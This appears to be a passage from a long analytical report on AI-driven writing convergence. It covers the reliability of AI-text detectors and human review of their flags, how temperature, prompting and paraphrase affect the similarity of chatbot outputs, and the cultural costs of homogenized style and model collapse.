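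Duolingo's proctors review each flag by watching a recording of the test. Duolingo researchers tested this safeguard by attaching fake copy-typing flags to 170 sessions in which neither the software nor the proctors had found any sign of cheating (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025, *When Machines Mislead*). The proctors, who did not know about the experiment, rejected only half of the fake flags.

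Duolingo then changed its guidelines so that irregular typing no longer counted as supporting evidence and proctors could uphold a flag only if they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. In a second experiment, with 170 other sessions, proctors rejected 71% of the fake flags. The table gives the share rejected for the three largest groups of test takers.

| Test takers | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
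|---|---|---|
| American, Canadian and French | 68% | 87% |
| Chinese | 18% | 71% |
| Indian | 40% | 58% |

Each group had only 15 to 30 people, so the percentages are imprecise, and the experiments took place five months apart. Still, the regions where the software made the most false flags include China and India, and proctors were less likely to reject fake flags for Chinese and Indian test takers than for Western ones. Human review may therefore worsen the unevenness it is supposed to correct. Under the stricter rules, proctors also rejected 13% of genuine flags, up from 9%, and some of those test takers may have been cheating.

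People who have picked up words like "underscore" from reading chatbots' prose are more at risk from a detector that scores style than from one that looks for long shared passages. Such imitation also makes false-match rates harder to measure. Ardito points out that essays from before 2023 are reliably human but increasingly dated, while newer ones may contain AI text. A teacher who sets a threshold using the older essays may therefore underestimate how often today's students match by chance.

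### The case against any use

Ardito argues that universities should not use AI detectors at all. Unlike a plagiarism report, which links to the copied source, an AI score gives the student nothing to check. Showing that a model can write the same sentence doesn't prove that the student used one, because a user can get a model to write almost any sentence.

The score also doesn't measure how much of the work a student did, which is what teachers care about. In Ardito's example, Alice writes a draft and has a chatbot polish it, while Bob has a chatbot write the whole essay and then changes some words and sentences. Alice did most of the work on her essay, but a detector may give her the higher score because her final wording came straight from the model.

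With a false-positive rate of 1%, an honest student who submits 70 essays during a degree has a 50.5% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99⁷⁰), assuming errors are random. If errors depend on a student's style, fewer students get a false flag, but some get one repeatedly. An accusation can be hard to fight. Ardito describes one student who cleared her name with the drafts that Google Docs had saved, and another who needed a lawyer and a linguist. About two thirds of teachers say they regularly use detection tools (Davalos and Yin, 2024, *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating*), so many students are at risk.

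Some of these objections are weaker against similarity matching, because the examiner can show the student the shared passage. But the examiner generated the text in the reference pool and the student has never seen it, so it is not a source in the way that a plagiarised article is. The student also needs the examiner's data to check how rarely unaided writers produce the same passage.

### The case for stronger use

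Hao answers calls for a ban by noting that cars cause accidents, but societies regulate them instead of banning them. The argument is most persuasive for standardised tests. Universities, employers and immigration authorities rely on the scores, so undetected cheating harms honest candidates and makes the test less useful to everyone. A testing company can also use answers from past tests to measure how often unaided essays match.

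ETS can hold, adjust or cancel a score without proving misconduct if it doubts that the answer shows the test taker's own ability. Suppose a long passage in the answer appears in many of the AI essays and in none of the thousands of old ones, and the keystroke record suggests copying. Cancelling the score would then be reasonable even if nobody could establish which chatbot the person used. But a cancelled score can cause someone to lose a job, a university place or a visa, so the test taker should at least be able to see the evidence and retake the test.

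This argument doesn't extend to most classrooms. Hao and Fauss set three conditions for using a detector in high-stakes decisions: its error rates must be known for a specified group of writers, it must still work after ordinary editing, and people must agree on what evidence is enough to conclude that AI wrote an essay. They consider the third condition the hardest to meet. A teacher with 30 essays on a new question can't establish the error rates that the first condition requires.

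### What a match justifies

A match gives a teacher good reason to ask questions but not to impose a penalty. The teacher should look for evidence other than the submitted text. A second detector analyzes the same text, so it may repeat the first one's mistake, and if the two disagree, the teacher still doesn't know which is right.

Each kind of supporting evidence has weaknesses. Saved drafts can show an essay taking shape over several days, but a student who wrote offline may have none, so missing drafts prove little. A keystroke record can suggest that someone copied a text, but not where the text came from. A student who wrote the essay should be able to explain its argument in an interview, though nerves or limited spoken English can make an honest student sound unsure. Hao also suggests setting some work in class, so that teachers can compare it with what students write at home.

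Institutions should set the rules before they find any matches. Hao recommends replacing each teacher's own judgement with shared guidelines that cover what detectors may be used for and how students will learn about them. The guidelines should also state which kinds of AI help are allowed, or Alice and Bob may face the same charge. Duolingo's experiments suggest that the wording of such rules matters, since proctors rejected many more fake flags once the rules required visible evidence.

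A university could run a similar check on its own reviewers by mixing pairs of student essays from before ChatGPT into their cases and counting how often they conclude that AI was involved in those essays.

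## How far do temperature, prompting and paraphrase weaken the signal?

Raising a chatbot's temperature does little to change its strongest preferences. Rewording the request changes its answers more. Paraphrasing an answer removes much of the wording it shares with other answers but leaves many of the shared ideas. People do all three in ordinary use, so an examiner has to allow for them even when nobody is trying to hide AI use.

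### Why a strong favourite survives a higher temperature

Temperature divides tokens' raw scores, so if the gap between two tokens is g, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one at temperature t are

odds = exp(g / t)

Researchers measure the gap between two tokens' scores in nats, units of the natural logarithm. A gap of 14 nats gives odds of about 1.2 million to 1 at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the highest setting OpenAI offers developers, the rarer token is about a thousand times more likely, but the odds are still about 1,100 to 1, so a user would almost never see it.

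Jang, Kim and Lee found gaps of this size in GPT-4o (*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, 2026). They told the model how often to give each answer, for example A 70% of the time and B 30%, and then asked for a single answer in each of 200 separate calls. With that instruction, it answered A every time. For each of the six such instructions they tried, one answer made up more than 94% of the replies.

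The table shows the gap between the two likeliest answers for four of the instructions, with the odds that follow from it.

| Shares the model was told to produce | Gap in nats | Odds at temperature 1 | Odds at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 3.75 | 43 to 1 | 6.5 to 1 |
| 50%, 50% | 9.21 | 10,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 70%, 30% | 14.75 | 2.5 million to 1 | 1,600 to 1 |
| 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | over 16 | over 8.8 million to 1 | over 2,900 to 1 |

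A temperature of about 17 would produce the 70–30 split. No temperature would produce an exactly even split, because raising the temperature shrinks the difference between the two logits but never reduces it to zero.

Some models newer than GPT-4o repeat their most common answer less often. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls, while GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in only 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, gave 47 every time.

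Temperature matters much more when the most likely answer has a smaller lead. In the earlier example, where one answer has a share of 85% and three have 5% each, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces the chance that two people get the same answer from 73% to 39%. If there are only two answers, and their log-probabilities differ by 14 nats at temperature 1, two people will still get the same answer 99.8% of the time at temperature 2.

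An essay probably involves some choices with many nearly equal options and others with one clear favorite. For example, a model may have a dozen nearly equal ways to word its opening sentence but strongly favor one opening anecdote. A higher temperature would then change the wording much more readily than the anecdote.

### What higher temperatures cost

*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that an OLMo model's continuations were as varied as the real text it had trained on at a temperature of about 1.9. But at that temperature the continuations fell outside the range of the real ones more often, and a separate language model assigned them lower probability, so some of the variety came from text that people don't write.

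*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) began its temperature tests at 2.0, where most of the models gave incoherent responses. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) studied models in conversation with each other and found that the range of ideas within a conversation was generally widest at intermediate temperatures.

Some evidence suggests that raising the temperature weakens the signal. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), models at low temperatures repeatedly gave the same answer to several survey questions. Higher temperatures greatly reduced this repetition and brought the answers closer to those of the real population, but also produced more invalid answers. Invalid output is a bigger problem in a student's essay than in a survey, where a researcher can discard it. Jang and colleagues found a smaller benefit on opinion questions. Raising GPT-4o's temperature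 from 1 to 1.5 reduced the distance between its answers and the real survey results from 0.479 to 0.463, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Temperature also affects whether answers are right. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) used tasks in programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, usually drawing 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. As temperature increased, the success rate on almost every question either fell from the start or rose to a single peak and then fell. Someone who wants one good answer therefore has little reason to choose a very high temperature, and ordinary chatbot apps usually don't let users set it.

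### The dispute over min-p

*Turning Up the Heat* (2024) introduced min-p sampling to keep text coherent at high temperatures. The method keeps a token only if its probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. If the fraction is 0.1 and the most likely token has a probability of 50%, min-p drops every token below 5%. If the most likely token has a probability of only 2%, the cutoff falls to 0.2%, so more tokens remain.

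Top-p sampling works less well at high temperatures. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) explains that the probabilities can become so flat that top-p has to include very unlikely tokens to reach its threshold. In *Min-k Sampling* (2026), a judging model's ratings of text sampled with top-p collapsed at very high temperatures, while its ratings of min-p text held up fairly well.

Those results concern coherence, and greater coherence does not imply greater variety. At a given temperature, min-p can only remove options. If the program applies the temperature first, a token survives only when its gap from the likeliest token is at most

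t × ln(1 / b)

With b at 0.1 and a temperature of 2, the limit is 4.6 nats. In three of the four cases in the table above, min-p would remove the second answer. *p-less Sampling* (2025) also found that min-p's outputs were less varied than those of most other methods at high temperatures, though greater variety came with less accurate answers.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues tried the sampling method min-p, but most pairs of answers remained very similar. They concluded that more general solutions would have to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about others, especially if that method was never shown to increase variety. They rely on *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), an earlier critique by some of the same researchers. It reanalysed human ratings collected by min-p's developers, including the third that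 the developers had left out of their original evaluation. The full ratings showed no advantage for min-p in quality, diversity or the balance between them.

The objection is sound. Min-p may well make high temperatures more usable, but it did not reduce similarity, as we would expect from the formula.

### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues then tried changing the prompt, a remedy that Jiang and colleagues had not tested. They asked their 15 models for metaphors on the same 12 topics, using a plain request and five rewordings. One rewording asked for a "creative" metaphor, and another told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery.

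All five rewordings made the answers' embeddings more varied. The poet version raised the number of independent directions covered by the pooled answers from about 44 to 120. Longer answers cannot explain the added variety, because the version with the largest gain produced the shortest answers.

The gain in ideas was much less certain. A language model sorted the answers by their main idea, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be chance. Among answers the model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. That would cut the chance that two people both receive it from 23% to 12%. But the share of answers the model could not classify roughly doubled, to between 39% and 45%, and nobody checked whether the stranger metaphors were good.

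These prompts asked for originality, but people also vary their requests without meaning to. Jang and colleagues measured the effect of such variation by having GPT-4o answer survey questions as various imaginary people while they changed the phrasing, the order of the options and the position of the person's description. The table shows how much each change raised the entropy of repeated answers.

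| Change | Rise in entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Phrasing, order and position | 0.417 |
| Temperature raised from 1 to 1.5 | 0.069 |
| Spacing, punctuation and opening words | 0.003 |

Rewording had six times the effect of the higher temperature. In another test, four open models answered open-ended questions, such as what the country's most important problem was. Using ten paraphrases of each question raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 nats on average, equivalent to about 2.7 times as many equally common answers. Some of this increase reflects only differences in wording, because the same answer phrased in two ways counted as two answers.

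Rewording a question makes answers less similar because a model's most common answer can differ from one wording to another, as it did for "gemstone" and "precious stone". Two students who paste in the teacher's exact question are therefore more likely to receive similar essays than two who describe the assignment in their own words.

Adding personal material to prompts also makes a model's outputs less similar. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), the average similarity between pieces of fiction written by a model fell from 0.682 with a basic prompt to 0.580 with a detailed prompt that included an individual biography. Texts based on the same biography scored 0.71, so the variety seems to come from differences between the biographies, and a detailed prompt alone would not be enough. The language a model reasons in also matters. *Language of Thought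 Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning in a mixture of languages at temperature 1 gave about as much variety as reasoning in English at temperature 2.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks a model for several answers and an estimated probability for each. They argue that typicality bias has the most effect when the user asks for one joke, and that asking for a range of jokes should bring out more of the variety the model learned in pretraining.

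In tests on poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling raised semantic diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of a direct request. When a 70-billion-parameter Tülu model was asked for poems after DPO, direct requests kept 24% of the base model's diversity and Verbalized Sampling kept 67%. Verbalized Sampling also beat direct requests at every temperature tested between 0.4 and 1.4, so it can be combined with changes in temperature.

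People noticed the difference too. They rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list gave nearly all of the improvement. Stating the probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

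These gains may not carry over fully to texts by different people. The main diversity scores pool 30 answers from six lists of five, so they include variety within each list, but a person normally uses only one item. Different users may also get similar lists. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for ten lists of 20 random draws, the order was almost the same in all ten. If lists of five jokes were equally repetitive, two users would see the same jokes. They would choose the same one 20% of the time if they picked at random, and every time if both took the first.

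Karouzos and colleagues conclude that lost variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning by changing how people use a finished model. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, since the only such change they tested was having models skip their written reasoning. The results for rewording and Verbalized Sampling show that users can recover a good deal of variety without retraining, but not that they can recover all of it. A third of the base model's diversity was still missing in the Tülu test, and the rewordings had no clear effect on the number of ideas.

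### Paraphrase and editing

Paraphrase affects matching words and matching ideas very differently. If an editor changes one word in ten at random, a given run of three words survives intact 73% of the time (0.9³), a run of ten 35% and a run of twenty 12%. Paraphrase therefore removes long identical passages first, and these are the most convincing evidence of a shared source.

Ideas survive paraphrasing better than wording does. In the rewriting tests by Sourati and colleagues, most texts kept a similarity above 0.95 to their originals. An essay can therefore keep the same argument, examples and order after nearly every sentence has changed.

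But shared ideas are weaker evidence, because people writing without AI often share them too. The student also no longer has a matching passage to inspect and challenge.

In the earlier example of a class of 300, 20% of students used AI, and a match occurred for 40% of those students and 1% of the others. If editing cuts the 40% to 10%, the likelihood ratio falls from 40 to 10, and the chance that a matched student used AI falls from 91% to 71%. The absence of a match then provides almost no evidence against AI use, since a student without one still has a 19% chance of having used AI, compared with 20% before the test.

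Editing also changes which students get caught. Those who left the most text intact still match, but they did not necessarily rely on AI the most, as the example of Alice and Bob showed.

AI paraphrase can even create a resemblance, because it makes different people's texts more alike in style. If a student writes an essay alone and then asks a chatbot to polish it, the essay may look more like those of other AI users.

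### Matching against a company's stored answers

Another proposal is for AI companies to keep their chatbots' answers and let examiners search them. Unlike a reference pool, a complete archive would contain the answer the student received, whatever the prompt and temperature. Only later editing would weaken the match, and a search by meaning could still find many edited texts.

A large archive would produce false matches. If an unaided essay has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching any given stored answer, the examiner should expect ten false matches in an archive of ten billion answers. Searching only the weeks before the deadline would reduce that number. Requiring long shared passages would too, but it would again miss edited texts.

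One company's archive is also incomplete. It contains nothing from competitors, and no company has a record of what people generate with models on their own computers. Deleted conversations would be missing unless the company kept them against the user's wishes.

The privacy risk could be high, because people discuss their health, relationships and legal troubles with chatbots. A search tool that returned only a similarity score would reveal less than one that returned text, but someone could still submit guesses to learn what others had discussed. The company would have to store sensitive answers for longer, and teachers would have to send it students' work.

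A match would not prove that the chatbot wrote the essay either. If a student pastes in a finished essay and asks for corrections, the chatbot's reply will contain most of the student's words, and the archive will hold a near-copy of the student's essay. To rule this out, the examiner would need to see the student's messages too, which is even more intrusive.

### What writers did when warned

An experiment with saved chats gives an idea of how much people edit. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write short opinion pieces for and against remote work, with a Claude chatbot beside the text box. About half saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their submission, with no mention of a penalty.

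Tabach compared each piece with the chatbot's replies to the same writer. The overlap score was the highest of three measures: the share of the piece's three-word sequences that also appeared in a reply, the longest copied passage relative to the length of the piece, and the total amount of shared text. A score of 1 means the writer pasted in a reply unchanged.

The median score was 0.978 without the warning and 0.953 with it. Of the 41 pieces, 35 scored above 0.6, so most writers had kept a reply largely intact, even when they expected a detector to check their work. However, the warned writers spent longer on the task and exchanged more messages with the chatbot, and a few wrote without it.

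The sample was too small to meaningfully test the difference between the groups. The writers also had little reason to edit, since nothing depended on the result, and a short tutorial had encouraged them to use the chatbot. Students who risk a penalty might edit far more.

The scores compare each writer's piece with that writer's own chat, so they do not show that different writers' pieces resembled each other. They are better evidence for checking a piece against stored answers than for comparing submissions with each other. Even this small archive was incomplete, because a software fault left one writer's session with no recorded reply.

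Tabach also showed 251 people pairs of pieces, one from each group, and asked which piece a human had written. They chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. Excluding one warned writer who had never used the chatbot lowered this to 52%. The statistical test overstates the certainty of this small difference because it treated all 1,999 choices as independent, although the same judges and the same 41 pieces appeared repeatedly.

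### Which signals survive

When people paste in a chatbot's reply with few changes, as most of Tabach's writers did, their text shares long passages with that reply. Two students' work shares long passages only if the chatbot gave both of them nearly the same text, which is less likely when their prompts differ. Strongly preferred ideas still appear despite differences in temperature and some differences in prompting. A stored answer is the only evidence that neither temperature nor prompting affects at all.

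Deliberate rewriting removes most of the evidence found in wording, whether the examiner compares submissions with each other, a reference pool or an archive. Shared ideas and their order can remain, but they rarely justify suspecting one person. Those similarities also disappear if the writer supplies a different plan, though more of the work is then the writer's own.

Editing can also make estimates for a whole group too low. If it cuts the match rate among AI users from 40% to 10% and the examiner still assumes 40%, the examiner will estimate that about 5% of a class used AI when 20% did. When people have reason to rewrite, a low match rate is therefore weak evidence of how many used AI.

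## What does culture lose if writing converges?

If writing converges, groups might have fewer ideas to draw on, minority and regional styles might weaken, texts might reveal less about their writers, and future people and models might have less human writing to learn from. The evidence is much better for some of these losses than for others, and some convergence may be worth having.

### The case that the loss is serious

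Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) make the broadest argument in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They start from the premise that societies solve problems better when their members differ in language, perspective and reasoning. Language models reproduce the most common patterns in their training data, and later training strengthens those patterns. As more people write and think with the same few models, they pick up the models' habits. Their writing then becomes training data for new models, which narrows those models further. Eventually, people may also come to share a narrower idea of what counts as credible speech or good reasoning.

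The steps of this argument rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Step | Main support | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Varied groups solve problems better | A 2004 result by Hong and Page, in which varied groups beat groups of the ablest individuals | Mathematical model and simulation |
| Models express a narrower range of views than people | GPT-3.5's answers to surveys on values and morals, over 1,000 runs, varied less than people's and were closest to Western ones | Measurement |
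| Users adopt a model's views | People who wrote with a model built to praise or criticise social media shifted their own opinions | Experiment |
| Users' writing narrows later models | Models trained on other models' output lose rare text | Experiments under artificial conditions |
| Society as a whole reasons less well | The earlier steps combined | Inference |

The opinion experiment used a model designed to take one side, so it shows that a writing assistant can influence people, but not that ordinary chatbots push everyone in the same direction. Much of the evidence on reasoning comes from models, not people. For example, step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o four times slower to learn a classification rule that had a few exceptions, but this doesn't show that people who read such reasoning lose other ways of thinking. Sourati and colleagues themselves list the long-term effects on people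 as an open question and note the lack of studies that follow users over time.

People who never use a chatbot could also feel the effect. In the university news article *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Grimmett quotes Sourati, who expects people to feel pressure to conform when everyone around them speaks in a certain way. Nobody in the article claims to have tested this prediction.

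### Fewer ideas for groups

The average of many people's estimates is often accurate because their errors partly cancel out. The errors cancel less if everyone consults the same source. If each of n people's errors has variance σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of c, the error of the group's average has variance

σ² × ((1 − c) / n + c)

Suppose people's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 10. A chatbot halves the standard deviation to 5 but introduces a correlation of 0.1 between their errors. For a group of five, the typical error of the group's average falls from 4.5 to 2.6. For a group of 100, it rises from 1.0 to 1.7, even though each member has become more accurate. The worry about collective reasoning is strongest for large groups. The experiments on assisted writing measured how similar people's texts were, not whether the writers made the same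 mistakes, so they don't show how correlated people's errors would be.

Chatbots might also narrow the range of facts that people come across. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) gave 27 models 200 differently worded English requests, such as a request for an essay, on each of 155 topics. A language model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated the effective number of claims per topic, after adjusting the samples so that a model with many rare claims would not look less varied than it was.

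For comparison, they took up to 40 of Google's top results for each topic. These pages contained the equivalent of 3,110 equally common claims on average, while the most varied model, GPT-5, reached 2,621. Models without search results averaged about 940, and giving them search results added roughly 660. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones.

But most model families became more varied with each release between late 2022 and 2025, which counts against the idea that models have been steadily narrowing. Alibaba's Qwen was the exception. GPT-5 was the newest OpenAI model in the study, so if the trend has continued, later models may now be as varied as search results. The count also doesn't measure quality, since a false or trivial claim on a web page adds as much variety as an important one.

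Critics can reasonably ask whether models are narrower than the sources people would otherwise have used. People who ask a chatbot about democracy might instead have all read the same top search result or Wikipedia article. Forty web pages fairly represent what the web offers, but few people read that many. If most readers stop at the first page, a chatbot that answers each person a little differently could even increase the variety of claims that a population sees. Wright and colleagues show that models offer less variety than the web, but not that people who use models learn less varied things.

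The objection is weaker for writing. Human baselines now exist for some open-ended questions, and the control groups in experiments on AI-assisted writing show what people write without AI. Their texts were more varied than the assisted ones.

### Minority and regional styles

If models favour the most common ways of writing, people whose styles are less common have the most to lose. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested this in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived in one country all their lives. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half wrote without AI, and the rest could accept or ignore suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

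The suggestions had a clear Western slant. Before Indian participants had named a food or festival, the AI's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. Most participants ignored these suggestions and wrote about what they had in mind, but their descriptions still changed. An essay on Diwali written without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while one written with AI described family gatherings, joyous celebrations and a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

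When an Indian and an American wrote on the same topic, the average cosine similarity between their texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, a rise of 0.44 standard deviations. Texts also became more alike within each country, but by less (0.26 standard deviations for Indians and 0.33 for Americans). To see which group's writing moved more towards the other's, the team compared AI-assisted texts from one country with unassisted texts from the other. AI moved Indians' texts towards Americans' unassisted style by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' texts towards Indians' by 0.12.

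A classifier trained to tell Indian from American texts was right 90.6% of the time on texts written without AI and 83.5% on texts written with it. On the emails, which had no food or festivals to reveal the writer's nationality, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time, since 36 of the 65 people who used AI were Indian. The AI's suggestions did not significantly reduce errors in the Indian texts, so better grammar does not explain the change.

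These results are less certain than their p-values suggest. The main test treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, although they came from only 118 people and each text appeared in many pairs. Agarwal and colleagues also did not test whether the difference between 0.22 and 0.12 could be due to chance. Indians accepted more of the AI's text (53% of their characters, compared with 42% for Americans), which could by itself have moved their writing further. Agarwal and colleagues regard this heavier reliance as part of the harm, which is reasonable if it would also occur outside the experiment. The results support a shift towards American style, but they provide little evidence of how large it would be in other countries, or with a chatbot that knew where the writer lived.

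Wright and colleagues found a similar slant in facts. For eight countries, they checked which claims in the models' answers appeared in the English or local-language Wikipedia. The English version was better represented for five countries, and the local version was never significantly ahead. Someone who asks in English about an event in one of these countries is therefore more likely to get the account English speakers wrote.

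More variety would not always solve this. Dhingra distinguishes erasure, in which a group disappears from a model's answers, from stereotyping, in which it appears only in fixed roles. Telling a model to write as a member of the group can replace erasure with stereotyping. Sourati and colleagues cite an example in which a model playing a person with impaired vision began its opinion on immigration by noting that it could not see the US-Mexican border. Such an answer makes the texts more varied without adding anything a person with impaired vision would be likely to say.

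### Less of the writer in the text

AI rewriting can also remove clues to a writer's age, personality or politics, as Sourati found with another team. Sourati and colleagues accept that losing those clues may protect people from surveillance and discrimination, and someone polishing a job application may want that protection.

The article gives a medical example of a harmful loss. People at risk of Alzheimer's disease may drop small words such as "the" and "is", repeat themselves and misspell words. An AI edit would correct all of these and could hide an early warning. The risk is plausible, but the article gives no case in which AI editing has delayed a diagnosis, and a doctor could ask for speech or unedited writing instead.

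Distinctive writing may also matter to other people, who enjoy it or define their own style against it. A writer deciding whether to accept a chatbot's wording has little reason to consider these people. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) model this formally in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* and predict how styles would change under different kinds of AI system.

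### How shared and personalized models would affect style

The paper describes each style as a set of probabilities over features such as words and sentence structures. Writer i has a current style pᵢ and a preferred style rᵢ, and the AI has an output style q. After each use, the writer's style becomes

new pᵢ = (1 − α) pᵢ + α ((1 − λ) rᵢ + λq)

where α is how fast the writer adapts and λ is how much the writer conforms to the AI, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

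Suppose Ana prefers to open 20% of her paragraphs with a question and Ben prefers 60%. The AI starts at 10%, and both writers have a λ of 0.5. The table shows where their styles settle.

| AI system | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Shared and fixed | 15% | 35% | 20 points |
| Shared and updated on both writers' texts | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Personalized, with two thirds of the feedback from the user's own texts | 25% | 55% | 30 points |

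With a fixed shared model, each writer settles halfway between a preferred style and the AI's. If the AI keeps learning from its users, it drifts from 10% to the average of their preferences, 40%. The writers then gather around their own average instead of the company's original style, but the gap between them is the same as before. With personalized models, the gap is the original one multiplied by

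(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

where ρ is the share of feedback that comes from the user's own texts. At two thirds, three quarters of the gap survives, and at 1 all of it does.

The feedback loop that worries Sourati and colleagues therefore need not narrow style further when everyone conforms equally, but it can when some people conform more than others. In simulations with 100 writers, ten abstract features and varying levels of conformity, the updated shared model left less variety than the fixed one. Thejaswi and colleagues caution that which model leaves less variety depends on the settings, which they did not take from real data.

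The model's most doubtful assumption is that preferences never change. Ana always wants to open 20% of her paragraphs with a question, and would return to that if she stopped using AI. The greater worry is that people who read enough AI prose will come to prefer it. If rᵢ also moved towards q, variety could keep falling long after it levels off in this model.

The paper then lets writers choose how much to conform. Conforming makes a text easier to read, which is worth b, but a writer also loses something by abandoning a preferred style (c) and by standing out less from other writers (θ). If all writers have the same values and their quirks are unrelated, the level each chooses and the level that would be best for everyone are

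chosen λ = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

best λ = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c)

as long as the numerators are positive. With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, writers choose 0.67 when 0.5 would be best. They conform too much because each counts only the loss of their own distinctiveness, and ignores that their conforming also leaves everyone else with less to stand out from. This is a precise version of the social dilemma that Doshi and Hauser described for stories.

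If nobody values distinctiveness, θ is 0, the formulas agree, and convergence is just useful standardization. The argument that losing style is harmful therefore depends heavily on θ, which the paper does not measure. It also depends on writers having different quirks. If two people share quirks and one of them conforms, the other can stand out more.

### Less human writing to learn from

Training a model on earlier models' output can cause *model* collapse, a decline over successive models. It differs from *mode* collapse, in which a single model gives narrow answers. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) explain how rare text disappears first. An expression found in one text in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 texts (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If it is absent, a model that trained only on that sample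 and matched its frequencies exactly would never produce it, and neither would later models trained the same way on that model's output. The remaining rare expressions face the same risk in each generation.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next version on the replacement, and repeated the process. Later versions produced more text to which the first would have assigned a high probability, along with some strange text that the first would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation's training set, performance declined only slightly. They generated text by searching for probable continuations, which favours common wording and so probably made the loss worse.

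Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the public overestimates the danger of model collapse. They found eight definitions of the term in 28 publications, and note that many prominent studies throw away all earlier data after each generation, which real developers have no reason to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models did not collapse when AI text was added to human text instead of replacing it. However, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) found that harm generally persists in mixed data unless the AI share becomes vanishingly small.

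These two results can both be true if AI text does some harm that eventually levels off. The first concerns whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next, and the second whether a mixture does worse than the same amount of real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise cites a proof that models stay stable if the share of real data is high enough.

Even if the overall loss is limited, it may fall mostly on rare material, which Schaeffer and colleagues consider a real threat. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes this threat as the erasure of content from underrepresented cultures and languages. Counting how often each category appears could miss such a loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained image models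 partly on their own pictures of clothes and accessories. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. A dialect could similarly keep appearing in a model's output while losing its most characteristic expressions, though the researchers didn't test text.

Keeping old human writing protects both readers and models against much of this, but it can't replace writing that people would have produced later. An archive that stops in 2022 will contain no slang from 2030, and if people draft most new texts with AI, future archives may hold less new slang too. So far, Wright and colleagues have found that the claims in models' answers have mostly become more varied while AI text has spread, which is a good reason to doubt the most alarming forecasts. They did not measure style, so their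 finding is weaker evidence about that.

### Standardization can be useful

People standardized writing long before chatbots. Printers helped make spelling consistent, schools taught one form of grammar to millions of children, and newspapers made reporters follow a house style. Few readers would want to go back to every writer spelling as they pleased. A common standard let people from different regions understand each other, and literature remained varied. Fears about new technology are also old. Plato, for example, worried that writing would weaken memory.

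Sourati and colleagues reply that schools, books and search engines mainly gave people knowledge or methods, which people adapted as they applied them for themselves. A chatbot can supply the finished wording and the reasoning, and the same few systems do this for hundreds of millions of people. The difference in scale is real, but the contrast between supplying knowledge and supplying finished work is overstated. Newspaper editors also rewrite reporters' sentences, and many people reject or change what a chatbot offers. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants accepted only 12% of all the suggestions they saw.

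Standardizing language has also done harm. Schools that taught a standard language often taught children that their home dialect was wrong, and some of those dialects declined. People gained a wider readership but lost local variety, and AI could bring the same tradeoff. A chatbot may also suggest examples and arguments, which spelling rules left writers free to choose.

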